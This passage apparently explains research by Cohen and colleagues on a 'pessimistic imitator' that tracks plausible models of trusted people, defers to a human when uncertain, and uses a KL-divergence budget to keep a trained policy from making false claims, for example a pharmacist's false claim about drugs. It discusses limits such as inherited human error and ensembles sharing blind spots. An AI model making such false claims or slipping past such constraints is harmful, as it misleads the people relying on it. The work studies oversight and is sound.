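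Suppose three models of a pharmacist remain plausible. They assign probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero to the false claim about the drugs, and 99%, 99.9% and 100% to the warning. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each response, so it gives the false claim zero and the warning 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, it asks. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from this reference never makes the false claim.

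If the true model of the trusted people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. In the inequality above, C is then 1 and ln C is zero, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the people. Cohen's team prove that the true model stays in the plausible set with high probability, as long as it was in the original collection and the test for plausibility is lenient enough.

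The drawback of a lenient test is that more models stay in the set and the imitator asks more often. The researchers cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all steps, so the probabilities shrink towards zero, though they may do so slowly. The proof would allow about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps, and requests could continue indefinitely.

No practical version exists, so nobody has tested one. No computer can come close to keeping track of every plausible model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in the group might overlook the same possibility.

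Even a perfect version would inherit the trusted people's mistakes. If pharmacists make the false claim once in a million answers, a KL budget of 1 nat still lets a policy make it up to 9.5% of the time. Combining the pessimistic imitator with a ratio cap of ten would limit the claim to one in 100,000 answers, provided a person was available to answer whenever the imitator deferred.
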